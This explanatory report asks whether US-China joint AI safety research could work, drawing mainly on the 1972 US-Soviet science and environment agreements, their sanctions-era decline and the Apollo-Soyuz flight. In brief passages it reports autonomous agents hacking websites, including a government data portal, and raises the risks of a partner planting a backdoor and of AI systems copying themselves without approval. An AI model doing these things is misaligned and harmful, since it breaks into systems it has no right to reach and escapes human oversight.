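# Joint AI safety research between rival states, and what earlier science agreements suggest about it

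## What is a joint research accord between rivals, and why would it cost little?

A joint research accord is an agreement between governments to do or fund scientific research together that does not limit what either may build. Rival states have signed many. American and Soviet leaders signed agreements on space, science and technology, health and the environment in a single week in Moscow in May 1972, according to Science News' *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces*. The United States and China signed a general science agreement in January 1979, weeks after establishing diplomatic relations.

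Many researchers now want the United States and China to cooperate in a similar way on the safety of artificial intelligence, partly because stronger measures look out of reach. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an article on the AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open in 2026. A research accord would commit the two governments to much less, and people mostly disagree about whether so small a commitment can achieve anything.

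Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems safer or check claims about them. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks online with little supervision. Some researchers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do, including whether it would help someone build a weapon. Others do verification research, looking for ways one party could check another's claims about its AI systems or computing hardware, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

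Safety work can also improve a model's general abilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, makes the model both safer and more capable. Such a gain in ability is called a capability spillover, and it is one reason a government might hesitate to do safety research with a rival.

### Three forms

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "cooperation" for both "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and "collaboration", in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent but undertook no joint work. The American and British AI safety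 institutes, government bodies that test AI models, collaborated when they ran a testing exercise together. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is coordination, since each government can act on it alone.

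A joint research accord is a promise to collaborate, and how much it commits the parties to depends on its form. The most common form between governments is the umbrella agreement. The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* describes it as a text that names broad areas where cooperation is desirable, sets general rules, and authorises agencies to sign their own agreements for specific work. The 1979 agreement between the United States and China is an example. Its text, in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), covers agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences, engineering and any other areas the two sides agree on. It also set up a joint commission of officials from both countries, who would normally meet once a year to plan and monitor the work. The Congressional Research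 Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements alongside it. No joint research happens under an umbrella agreement until a ministry signs a project agreement and finds the money.

A single joint project has its own goal, budget and end. A famous example is the Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, which brought American astronauts and Soviet cosmonauts together in orbit. Another is the Clean Energy Research Center, a $150 million project that the United States and China established in 2009. The two countries shared its costs equally, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. A project can sit under an umbrella agreement or stand alone. It is harder to fake than an umbrella agreement because others can see whether it achieved its goal, such as docking two spacecraft.

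Scientists or former officials from rival states can also meet regularly without speaking for their governments, which diplomats call "track two" dialogue. During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences did this for nuclear weapons. For AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese academics, and participants at a meeting in Venice identified verification research as a possible area for joint work. These dialogues are not accords, since no government signs anything, but scientists can use them to work out a proposal before any government has to take responsibility for it.

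### What "low-cost" means

The main concern with a joint research accord is how much it limits a state's freedom of action, and money comes second. On 23 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on environmental protection. Three days later Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which capped the missile defences each side could deploy and needed the consent of the US Senate. The environmental text, in the EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), lists eleven subjects, from air pollution to earthquake prediction, to be studied through exchanges of scientists, conferences, shared information and joint projects. It sets no limits on what either country could emit or build, so it provides for no inspectors.

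The US–China text of 1979 comes a little closer to inspection. In Article 7 each government promised its "best efforts" to let the other's people and equipment in and out, and to give access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. But this access was for doing the joint work, not for checking whether the other side was keeping a promise, and the text had no procedure for a scientist whose hosts refused to give her a sample.

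Both agreements use legally binding language but require little of the parties. They are full of words such as "shall", "parties" and "entry into force", which the Department of Energy lists as signs that governments mean to bind themselves in law. The parties bound themselves to "develop cooperation" on the basis of equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit, a duty that is hard to breach. Article 5 of the 1979 agreement also made all activity "subject to the availability of funds". According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreement's advocates praise it for guiding cooperation "without mandating activity".

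Such accords are easy to enter. Both agreements took effect on signature, and the 1979 one is not a treaty that the Senate must ratify. The two governments renewed it in December 2024 by an exchange of notes in Beijing, the South China Morning Post reported.

Leaving is also easy, though some agreements renew automatically and others expire unless extended. The US–Soviet environmental agreement ran for five years and then renewed for five more unless one side gave notice at least six months before the term ended. A later US–Soviet agreement on ocean studies, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, let either side leave on six months' written notice. The US–China agreement expires unless both governments extend it, so either can end it by declining to extend. It expired in October 2017, and at the end of January 2018 officials revived it for six months with a protocol backdated to the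 day after the expiry. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) contains the text.

A joint AI research accord would cost little by the standards of defence, but it could still overwhelm the agencies that had to run it, because their budgets are small too. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the yearly budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. An AI programme as large as the Clean Energy Research Center would therefore cost ten times the American agency's yearly budget.

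### What it costs all the same

An accord also takes staff time. Before American officials can conclude a binding agreement of this kind, the State Department must lead a review among the agencies concerned, which the Department of Energy's primer calls "Circular 175". Officials then have to attend commission meetings, run working groups and renew the agreement every few years. The last renewal of the US–China agreement took from August 2023 to December 2024, and for the first year the two governments kept the old text in force with six-month extensions.

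Security review takes more time, and each project must go through it. R&D World reported that under the renewed agreement, proposed projects need State Department approval and must pass a wider interagency review led by the White House, and that there is a way to end projects that go wrong.

Politicians who sign such an accord face criticism at home. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, condemning the renewal of the US-China science agreement as "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration". The charge is odd, because the agreement doesn't require anyone to start a project. But a government that signs one still has to answer the charge, and an accord on AI would draw more criticism than one on crop pests.

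Joint research can also put people and sensitive knowledge at risk. The renewed US–China science agreement includes a clause against arbitrarily detaining visiting researchers or banning them from leaving. American negotiators sought it because they were concerned about scholars doing fieldwork in China. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers. Joint safety research could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up with the leader, or reveal secrets from neighbouring fields. For example, a study of how AI might attack a power grid may require detailed knowledge of the grid. A partner acting in bad faith could also plant a hidden weakness, or "backdoor", in whatever the two sides build together.

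### Why rivals would want one

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. First, some risks are too great for any one state to manage, so the United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Second, a state that leads in a technology may share some of it out of self-interest, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Third, rivals may want to make each other more predictable. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Finally, a project may cost more than any one country can afford. Rival powers jointly fund ITER, an experimental fusion project, for this reason, though it was nine years behind schedule when they wrote.

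They offer these as plausible reasons, drawn from game theory and illustrated with cases, and do not try to measure how often each one motivates a government. Of the four examples, only ITER is strictly joint research. The nuclear safety designs were shared in only one direction, and Open Skies was a treaty allowing observation flights, which goes well beyond a research accord. The list is therefore decent evidence that rivals have motives to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that joint research is the form of cooperation that serves those motives.

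Shared risk is the motive that carries over most directly to AI. A system built by a company in one country can do damage in another, and in 2026 one did. OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The leading country's self-interest may carry over too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably kept AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, if sharing it revealed no commercial or security secrets.

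### Three claims and what each predicts

People who argue about these accords claim either that they build trust, that they leak information, or that they are symbolic. Each claim can be stated in a way that the historical record could contradict.

The two governments made the claim about trust in the 1979 agreement itself, affirming that scientific cooperation "can strengthen friendly relations". If the claim is right, we would expect joint work to come before an improvement in relations, not merely alongside it. We would also expect governments to afterwards accept things they had refused before, such as inspections or firmer agreements, and the change to reach officials who never met the scientists. The 1972 accords are hard to use as evidence for this because the leaders signed them in the same week as the missile treaty, and a general thaw could have produced both.

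The claim that an accord builds trust also faces a theoretical objection. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. A low-cost accord is close to the opposite, since a state with bad intentions could sign one as readily as a state with good ones. Anyone who defends the claim has to say that the trust comes from years of working together and hardly at all from the signature.

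Joint research between rivals may not always reflect trust. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping to advance arms control. The experiment gave the scientists a way to check each other's tests, which is most useful to governments that do not trust each other.

If accords leak technology, the weaker side should gain technology it lacked, and investigators should be able to trace it to the exchange rather than to published papers, purchases or spies. The stronger side should also push for basic science and the weaker side for applied work. Stec's *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact* reports that when American and Soviet officials discussed a new agreement in the 1980s, the Americans wanted to keep to basic science, while the Soviets at first argued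 for a return to the 1972 terms, which included access to applied technology. This matches the second pattern and is evidence of what each side wanted and feared, but it doesn't establish that anything leaked.

Some people use "symbolic" as praise for such an accord. An analyst in Asia News Network's *US, China renew long-standing science and technology agreement* praised the renewed pact's "symbolic value" and added that it reassures scientists that their governments support them, which is a practical effect. Critics who call an accord symbolic mean that it changes nothing. If they are right, the projects under it should be ones that would have happened anyway, their budgets should be small, and an agreement should be able to stay in force with little activity under it.

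A 1977 Congressional Research Service study of the US–Soviet oceans agreement found mixed evidence that the agreement made a difference. Soviet scientists had already joined the Deep Sea Drilling Project before it took effect, so it can hardly be credited with their participation. But the study also found that the agreement mattered inside the Soviet Union, where it gave official status to the kinds of projects scientists already wanted to carry out. It is also hard to tell how much the renewed US–China agreement matters. In *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy concede that cooperation between the two governments remains "highly constrained", but defend the agreement because it leaves room for new projects later. Whether such a framework is empty or merely held in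 reserve won't be clear until someone tries to use it.

All three claims could be partly true of one agreement. Officials from both countries praised the Clean Energy Research Center for its advances, while a number of American firms complained that it had strengthened Chinese competitors in fields such as electric vehicles. Under the 1972 US–Soviet science agreement, the two sides launched 11 working groups, each of which could have succeeded, leaked knowledge or done little independently of the others. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of a book-length appraisal of that agreement, Carey found that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty compared with what people had hoped for.

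## What did the 1972 US–Soviet science and environment agreements produce?

American and Soviet scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories for more than a decade before the Moscow summit of May 1972. An intergovernmental agreement of 1958 made this possible, and from 1959 the two national academies of sciences ran their own programme of visits, according to the National Academies' *U.S.-Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation*. In 1970 and 1971, officials in several US agencies began looking for ways to move from getting acquainted to solving problems together. According to a paper in the CIA's declassified files, two heads of delegation, one from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality and one from the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology, sent their governments a draft environmental agreement and a list of subjects it might cover.

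This preparatory work led to the four agreements signed by the leaders at the summit. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed the five-year agreement on science and technology on 24 May, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a history of the joint space flight. By the middle of 1974 the two governments had added seven more, on agriculture, transport, the oceans, atomic energy, energy, housing and the artificial heart.

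Nixon told Congress on 1 June 1972 that he hoped habits of cooperation under the agreements would give both sides "a steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". He was claiming more than that the science would be worth having, and the political and scientific results turned out quite differently.

### From the summit to a project

A joint commission oversaw the science agreement and had to meet at least once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow. In July 1972 the two sides chose six broad areas, including energy, water resources, chemical catalysis and the use of computers in management, and agreed to set up a working group of specialists for each. By October the groups had proposed 54 projects. The commission approved 28 of them in March 1973, and by the end of that year it had approved 44 projects in nine areas. Each project needed a coordinator in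 each country, and the two coordinators had to agree on a plan and arrange the exchange of papers, samples and people.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed this process for about its first 18 months. Its staff read the minutes and trip reports, interviewed officials in a dozen departments and agencies, and questioned several universities. The GAO's January 1975 report is the best account of how slowly the work moved. The computer group, for example, met in Washington for a week in October 1972. Its four American and six Soviet members described how each country organised its research, toured laboratories and businesses, and chose five topics, including the use of computers to manage large cities. A year later the United States had still not named anyone to lead the projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of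 American basic research and ran most of the programme, told the auditors that the US side was deliberately holding back the pace to keep computer technology from flowing only one way.

Delays elsewhere had more ordinary causes. On 21 May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds and runs dams, wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information. The reply reached the American embassy three months later, and the Bureau did not have a translation until 30 September. The Soviet side proposed to send 22 people in late October and to hand over its information then. The Bureau postponed the visit because it wanted the information first and cold weather was coming.

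The environment agreement used a similar structure, with a joint committee in place of a commission. The committee approved 30 topics at its first meeting, in Moscow in September 1972. By November 1973 there were 17 working groups, which had held at least 24 meetings and identified 109 topics. The GAO thought this was too many and argued that fewer projects, properly funded, would produce more. The State Department, the NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed.

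### Each side pays

Congress voted no money specifically for either agreement. American agencies paid for joint projects out of their ordinary budgets, so the projects competed with the agencies' regular work for funds. The environment programme had cost the United States about $500,000 by September 1973. The NSF gave universities about $250,000 for chemical catalysis in the first year. One project leader with a $50,000 grant could not find an American scientist who was qualified, spoke Russian and wanted to take part. Translation cost about $10 a page, and the chairman of the marine pollution group could not evaluate the technical papers the Soviets had given him because there was no money to translate them.

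Each country usually paid its own delegation's costs. This suited the Americans better than the Soviets, who were short of foreign currency and proposed that the host pay instead. Some US agencies believed they had no legal authority to do this, while others did it under what the GAO considered the wrong authority. Five of the 14 project leaders the GAO asked said the dispute could harm their projects. Although the sums were small, the Soviet side responded by keeping its delegations small, so some subjects went without a specialist.

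The agencies disagreed on a remedy. Agencies in charge of whole agreements wanted each project to compete for money on its merits, while those that had to do the work, such as the Interior Department, wanted a central fund because they expected a Soviet project to lose any contest with a domestic one.

### What the working groups did

The GAO concluded that the meetings had produced rapport and publicity, but that the information exchanged had been limited and "of little technical benefit to the United States". It also warned that the programmes were too new to judge, so their results a decade after the summit are a fairer test.

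The administration sent Congress a report on fiscal years 1981 and 1982, kept in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder, in which each agency listed its projects, hours and spending and judged which side had gained more. By then, 14 working groups had existed under the science agreement. The NSF supported 11 of them, which is probably why Carey counts 11 in his review. Seven of those 11 were still active in 1981.

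Work under the science agreement was small in scale, and mostly consisted of a few specialists at a time spending two weeks in the other country. The NSF spent $397,982 on the programme in fiscal 1981, which began in October 1980, and its records list 21 joint meetings and visits that year. American scientists spent 3,736 hours on them and Soviet scientists 3,744, which on either side is less than two people working full time for a year. The United States had already cut the programme back after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so these figures are lower than in its best years.

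Some of the joint work was good. In written assessments that the NSF requested in November 1981, its American chairmen rated physics highest. Both countries had sent strong researchers since about 1977, and in some fields American experimenters had data or equipment that Soviet theorists could make sense of. The heat transfer group was new, but Soviet laboratory analysis had already helped Americans interpret Voyager spacecraft data from Io, one of Jupiter's moons, in an "impressively short time". Metallurgists obtained data they had long wanted on electroslag remelting, a way of purifying steel that the Soviet Union had pioneered, but their other projects went less well. A shipment of American electrodes got lost on the way to the Soviet Union, and a box of Soviet specimens went to a third country by mistake. The Americans stopped exchanging people in two areas because they could not get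 into the Soviet institutes that did applied work.

The results depended a good deal on who ran the Soviet side. In one microbiology project it was an industrial ministry, and the Americans struggled for years to reach the basic researchers they wanted to meet. Things improved in 1981, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences took an active part in a joint conference.

#### Earthquakes in Tajikistan

Earthquake prediction, which came under the environment agreement, is an example of a useful project. The Soviet Union had mountains with frequent earthquakes, large new reservoirs and long records, while the Americans had better instruments. By June 1974 US technicians were in the Soviet Union comparing their equipment side by side with Soviet equipment. The EPA hoped the work would confirm a Soviet technique for more accurate prediction.

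The two sides set up networks of instruments at the Nurek reservoir in Tajikistan and the Toktogul reservoir in Kyrgyzstan to study earthquakes that reservoirs can set off. They put another network near Garm, in the Tajik mountains, and installed 19 instruments elsewhere in the republic to record strong shaking. They also measured how full-sized buildings near Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, vibrated after explosions. Teams in Moscow, Colorado and California broke rock samples in the laboratory to look for changes that come before a fracture. Others searched records of small earthquakes for patterns that might come before a large one.

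In 1983, American officials judged that the United States had gained most from the environment agreement in earthquake prediction, nature conservation and climate. The earthquake work mainly gave Americans data and access to places that Westerners rarely saw. It didn't produce a method of prediction, and seismologists still have no reliable one. A project can be worth the money even if it misses its stated goal, particularly when one country has the instruments to study earthquakes in the other.

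#### A generator that nobody tested

The most expensive failure was a project on magnetohydrodynamic generators, which began in the science agreement's energy group. These generators make electricity without a turbine, by driving very hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. Engineers hoped they would get more power out of coal with less pollution. The Soviet Union had the world's only pilot plant, outside Moscow, and the plan was to test American equipment there. In 1974 the Interior Department put the project's overall cost at $3 million.

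The project later passed to the separate energy agreement. By 1982 the United States had spent $4 million on a superconducting magnet, which the two sides used seven times in a Soviet test facility, and roughly $10 million on a channel for the pilot plant. The Soviet Union had spent about $20 million on the facility, which it built specially for the joint work. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington postponed all work under the energy agreement. A Soviet team came to the United States in the autumn of 1980 to finish the reports on two earlier tests, but little joint work followed. The channel was never sent to Moscow and went into storage in the United States.

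Politics stopped the generator project, leaving each side with hardware that was of little use without the other's. The GAO had praised this kind of mutual dependence in the Apollo–Soyuz flight because it gave both sides a reason to finish, and they did so before relations broke down. The generator still needed years of work when the project stopped. The Tajik seismographs had been yielding data since the 1970s, and a halt in 1980 could not erase the data already collected.

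### Who gained more?

Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was gaining more from the exchange, and the early evidence supported them. Of the 11 environmental chairmen the GAO interviewed, six expected a strict exchange of know-how to favour the Soviets and five thought the programmes could benefit both countries. Under the science agreement, project leaders who knew something about Soviet work expected both sides to gain equally on four projects and the Soviets to gain more on four others, and much more on two of those.

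The critics' best example was the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest in the United States. The US government refused a Soviet request to visit it because Soviet officials had three times refused to let Americans visit a comparable dam. The Soviets then got a two-day tour and some technical information through an American company whose equipment was installed there, and the United States lost its bargaining power over the Soviet dam. Soviet officials could approach American agencies or firms, but Americans who wanted Soviet technology could ask only the Soviet government.

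In 1977 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton took a more relaxed view. It reviewed the academy's own exchanges, which ran alongside the 1972 agreements, and drew on surveys of more than 100 American participants. The panel found that Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, but expected the balance to even out. It valued less tangible gains, such as keeping up with Soviet research that would otherwise have been hard to follow, above the scientific ones. It was not very worried about the transfer of sensitive technology because the programme dealt with basic science.

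Later assessments of individual fields gave only limited support to the general complaint that the Soviets gained more from the agreements. The American coordinators judged that the Soviet side gained more in cancer research, but that the United States gained more in housing, because the Soviet lightweight concrete industry was larger and more sophisticated. The Soviets also supplied American particle physicists with a detector worth about $4 million and a lithium lens worth more than $1.5 million. One project under the science agreement, on concretes that contain polymers, unexpectedly contributed to American military work. Its American participant used what he had learned to win a contract for building bases for the MX, an American nuclear missile.

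These verdicts came mostly from people who were running the projects, and by 1983 they were writing for a Congress that had specifically asked about the risk of technology transfer. They therefore had a motive to report a good balance. They also lacked figures for the Soviet side, since the NSF said it could not make even a rough estimate of Soviet spending. But the same officials reported some areas as poor bargains, which is a reason to take their favourable reports seriously.

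*Cooperation in Science and Technology* (Ailes and Pardee, 1986) covers only the science agreement, in far more detail. It compares the working groups' activities, participants, funding and publications, and has chapters on individual groups. According to Carey, a few groups started quickly and did respectable work, several produced little, and some that started late lost their chance when the agreement ended. In *Échanges scientifiques et transferts de technologie*, Moore (1986) similarly found that the value varied widely from one part of the agreement to another, though the United States could gain overall even after counting the technology it might give away. He also found that the hoped-for political benefits had not come, and wanted any future agreement to be based on a careful estimate of the scientific gains.

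After these studies, the Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (January 1986) repeated the complaint, describing the benefits of exchanges since 1958 as asymmetrical. According to an American assessment held by the National Security Archive, written while the two governments were discussing a new science agreement, Soviet leaders still expected to gain on balance but probably feared becoming dependent on Western technology, letting Americans see inside Soviet science, and losing scientists to defection.

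Some of the American chairmen working on the environment conceded that, on a strictly technical level, the United States did not have much to gain. But they told the GAO that everyone benefits wherever the environment improves, because pollution and climate cross borders, so a Soviet gain is partly an American one. This reasoning supports cooperation on cleaning up an ocean much better than it supports cooperation on computers.

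### Science agreements as sanctions

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration sharply reduced money and support for the exchanges, allowing only low-profile work that substantially benefited the United States. Two years later the Polish government, under Soviet pressure, imposed martial law. The Reagan administration held Moscow responsible. As one of its sanctions, it let three agreements (space, energy, and science and technology) lapse when they came up for renewal in mid-1982, so it did not have to break any promise.

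The environment agreement was due to expire in the same season but was extended, partly because of timing and partly because of its subject. The administration decided to extend it in November 1981, a month before martial law in Poland, on the advice of the EPA and other agencies and with the agreement of the State Department and the National Security Council. The administration's stated policy was to continue work of particular benefit to the United States, especially in health, safety and the environment, and the two health agreements also got five-year extensions. The general science agreement had no comparable base of support, and the word "technology" in its title probably counted against it.

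Survival on paper meant less than it sounds. The State Department compared American participation in exchanges in 1982 with 1979, the last year before the sanctions:

| Agreement | US participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | What became of the agreement by early 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed, July 1982 |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed, June 1982 |
| Environment | 45% | Extended to 1987 |
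| Health and artificial heart | 54% | Extended to 1987 |
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Transport | 50% | Renewal talks ended after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |
| World oceans | 5% | Extended to December 1984 |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force but inactive |

Nixon had presented the science agreements as a sign of good relations, so withholding them was a natural way to show that relations were bad. The sanction risked no lives and little trade. Critics of the exchanges also thought Moscow gained more from them, in which case cutting them would hurt Moscow more.

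The US government's own papers are the best evidence against using the agreements as sanctions. In early 1984 State Department officials described the space agreement, which had expired "as a Poland sanction", as one of the few that had clearly favoured the United States. One joint Antarctic cruise on a Soviet ship in 1982 had saved the US ocean agency about $1.25 million, but the next year the oceans agreement supported only a few routine visits. A ban on high-level contacts left the environment agreement without an American co-chairman, which made even trivial business hard to arrange. The Soviet side cut back too. The number of its environmental specialists visiting the United States fell from 69 to 37 in a year, and the cuts reached earthquake prediction and climate, where both countries had been doing well. Soviet officials said it was harder to get money for the work without the annual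 committee meetings. The State Department's review listed no Soviet concession to offset these losses.

The one modest gain was that the US side of the environment agreement, with less money to spend, kept the projects it valued most and so got more from each dollar. The GAO had recommended a similar approach in 1975 that did not involve sanctions.

Officials had kept the remaining agreements in force so that work could expand if relations improved. The same review found that activity under them was withering. Several health projects were due to finish within three years, and no one would start new ones without a clear signal from the administration. The review also found that American agencies were eager to resume work, so the vested interest Nixon hoped for had formed. But it had formed among technical agencies, which did not decide policy towards Moscow.

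The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a multilateral body, withstood the same pressure better. Scientific organizations from twelve countries, East and West, founded it in October 1972 and housed it near Vienna. Its researchers built mathematical models of shared problems such as energy supply. The United States belonged through the National Academy of Sciences, with NSF funding. The Reagan administration withdrew the funding and the academy gave up its membership, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took its place. Washington could not close the institute by declining to renew US support, because other countries also funded it, and it outlived the Soviet Union.

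The National Academy of Sciences imposed its own sanction in February 1980, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. It suspended joint seminars and new projects with Soviet organisations for six months, then kept the suspension in place for five years. It exempted visits by individuals, which it considered a matter for each scientist's conscience, and a new series of private talks on arms control, which it thought too important to stop.

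One purpose was to help Soviet scientists whom their government had jailed or refused permission to emigrate. By 1985, with Sakharov still in exile, the academy's council concluded that its contacts had weakened so much that it had no realistic hope of getting the Soviet academy to intervene for any of these scientists. After a long internal argument, the academy returned to full cooperation. The two academies signed a new agreement in 1986 with a short clause on "the environment affecting cooperation", a phrase both sides could accept and everyone understood to mean human rights. According to the National Academies, many new joint activities followed within a few months.

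## What did the Apollo–Soyuz flight achieve?

Unlike the other Moscow accords, the space agreement that Nixon and Kosygin signed in May 1972 named a specific project and set a date for it. An American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz would dock in orbit in 1975. They docked on 17 July of that year, 225 kilometres up. Over the next two days, three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other's ships and ran five joint experiments. According to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of a 1985 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, the flight was for many people the only memorable product of American–Soviet work in space.

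The fullest account of the project is *The Partnership*, the official history that NASA commissioned from Edward and Linda Ezell, which Apollo Explorer reproduces. The Ezells recorded the Houston meetings and read the project office's mail. They never went to the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials politely declined to discuss history with them. The book is therefore good on what NASA did and thought, but its judgments of what the Soviets gained are mostly American guesses.

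### Joining two spacecraft

The flight grew out of a 1970 American proposal that both countries fit future spacecraft with a common docking mechanism, so that either could rescue a stranded crew. Early in 1971 the talks turned to a test flight with existing craft. According to NASA, the Soviets suggested in June that an Apollo dock with their Salyut space station, but the two governments eventually settled on a Soyuz. Observers disagreed about why Moscow had accepted after refusing many earlier offers. Some pointed to its trouble with docking, including two failures in 1968 and 1969, and others to the prestige of appearing as America's equal.

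The two ships had incompatible air. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at low pressure, while Soyuz carried an ordinary mix of nitrogen and oxygen at sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who went straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness (the bends). NASA's engineers designed a docking module, an aluminium chamber that served as an airlock between the ships, and Apollo's manufacturer built it. The Soviets also lowered the pressure in Soyuz to help. When they rehearsed their half of the mission on Soyuz 16 in December 1974, the crew brought the cabin down to 510 millimetres of mercury, about two-thirds of sea-level pressure, as the Ezells report. Pure oxygen also feeds fires, so both sides had to certify everything the cosmonauts would carry into Apollo, including their flight clothes.

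The docking gear didn't match either. On earlier spacecraft one ship carried a probe and the other a socket, so two ships with the same half could not join. The new mechanism was androgynous, meaning both halves worked the same way and either ship could take the active part. Each country built its own half from drawings both had agreed on. As the ships touched, guides on two facing rings slid them into line and small latches caught. The active ship then pulled its ring back, which drew the hulls together, and stronger latches closed to make an airtight tunnel. In an emergency, explosive charges could release the latches.

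Five joint working groups handled flight plans, control systems, docking, communications and life support. Two technical directors, Glynn Lunney of NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev, a senior Soviet spacecraft designer, oversaw the groups. From April 1973 they talked by telephone every two weeks. The groups wrote agreed documents for each interface between the American and Soviet systems. Each side also wrote safety reports on particular dangers, such as fire or a latch opening by accident.

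The joint preparations were slow. One American chairman complained in his notes that translations were unreliable and that Russian took twice as long to speak as English. In Moscow in June 1973, the Soviet control group was "unprepared to and reluctant" to hand over data it had agreed to provide, and one of its leaders had to bring the data to Houston the following month. At the June meeting, Bushuyev was surprised by how much the American safety report disclosed, including the control failures on Gemini VIII and Apollo 13. The communications group fell so far behind with its documents that Lunney pressed for a full review in October. The review took place in Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war, while the two governments were airlifting arms to opposite sides, and neither the war nor the dispute over Sakharov came up.

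The crews trained together at Star City, the cosmonauts' base near Moscow, and in Houston, where the Soviets flew the Apollo simulator. Flight controllers attended lectures and practice sessions in each other's control rooms. NASA photographs show that its deputy administrator, George Low, and the American communications specialists visited the Baikonur launch site in May 1975 and saw the rocket and spacecraft for the mission. This access was unusual because, according to the OTA's history, the Soviet space programme drew no clear line between civilian and military work and was secretive about nearly all of it.

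### Meetings and money

The Ezells' table of joint meetings has 43 entries from October 1970 to April 1975, including the Moscow summit. Some sessions were long, such as the two months that Soviet radio specialists spent in Houston in early 1974 testing their equipment with the Americans'. But only about a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviets dealt with each other directly, according to Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Houston centre. Any trust the project built through personal contact was therefore limited to a few hundred people.

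NASA's planners first estimated the mission's cost at $267 million to $280 million. In February 1972 its managers set a ceiling of $250 million, which they could meet only by using an older Apollo left over from the Moon programme and dropping a planned survey of the Earth's resources. NASA later put the final cost at $214.2 million. According to the OTA's history, this leaves out a spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million, which the project got free, and nobody can compare the two countries' spending because the Soviet government never published its budget.

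Some of this money kept NASA's flight teams employed. The last crew of Skylab, the first American space station, came home in February 1974, and the Space Shuttle was years from flying. NASA had considered launching a second Skylab but dropped the idea in 1971 because it was too expensive. Kraft said the joint flight had been good for morale and had kept the team working. NASA therefore had its own interest in the project, unrelated to détente.

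### What each side learned

The engineers found they had solved the same problems in different ways. NASA tested its ships in elaborate simulators on the ground, while the Soviets preferred to fly theirs, often without a crew. When a part failed on Apollo, the astronauts switched to a spare and tried to continue, whereas a Soyuz crew came home as soon as possible. Soyuz was built to fly largely under automatic control from the ground, with the cosmonauts monitoring the systems. Some astronauts who were used to piloting their own craft told *Aviation Week* that in some areas Soyuz was less capable than America's first crewed capsule. The Soviets took offence, and Lunney warned his staff to keep their opinions out of the press.

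NASA also learned more about Soviet accidents than the Soviet public did at the time. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971. When Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station in August 1974, Bushuyev told Lunney that the crew had been testing an automatic docking system that the joint flight would not use, and a cosmonaut general repeated this to reporters in Houston. NASA received enough information about a failed Soyuz launch in April 1975 to be satisfied that the same fault would not recur on the joint flight in July.

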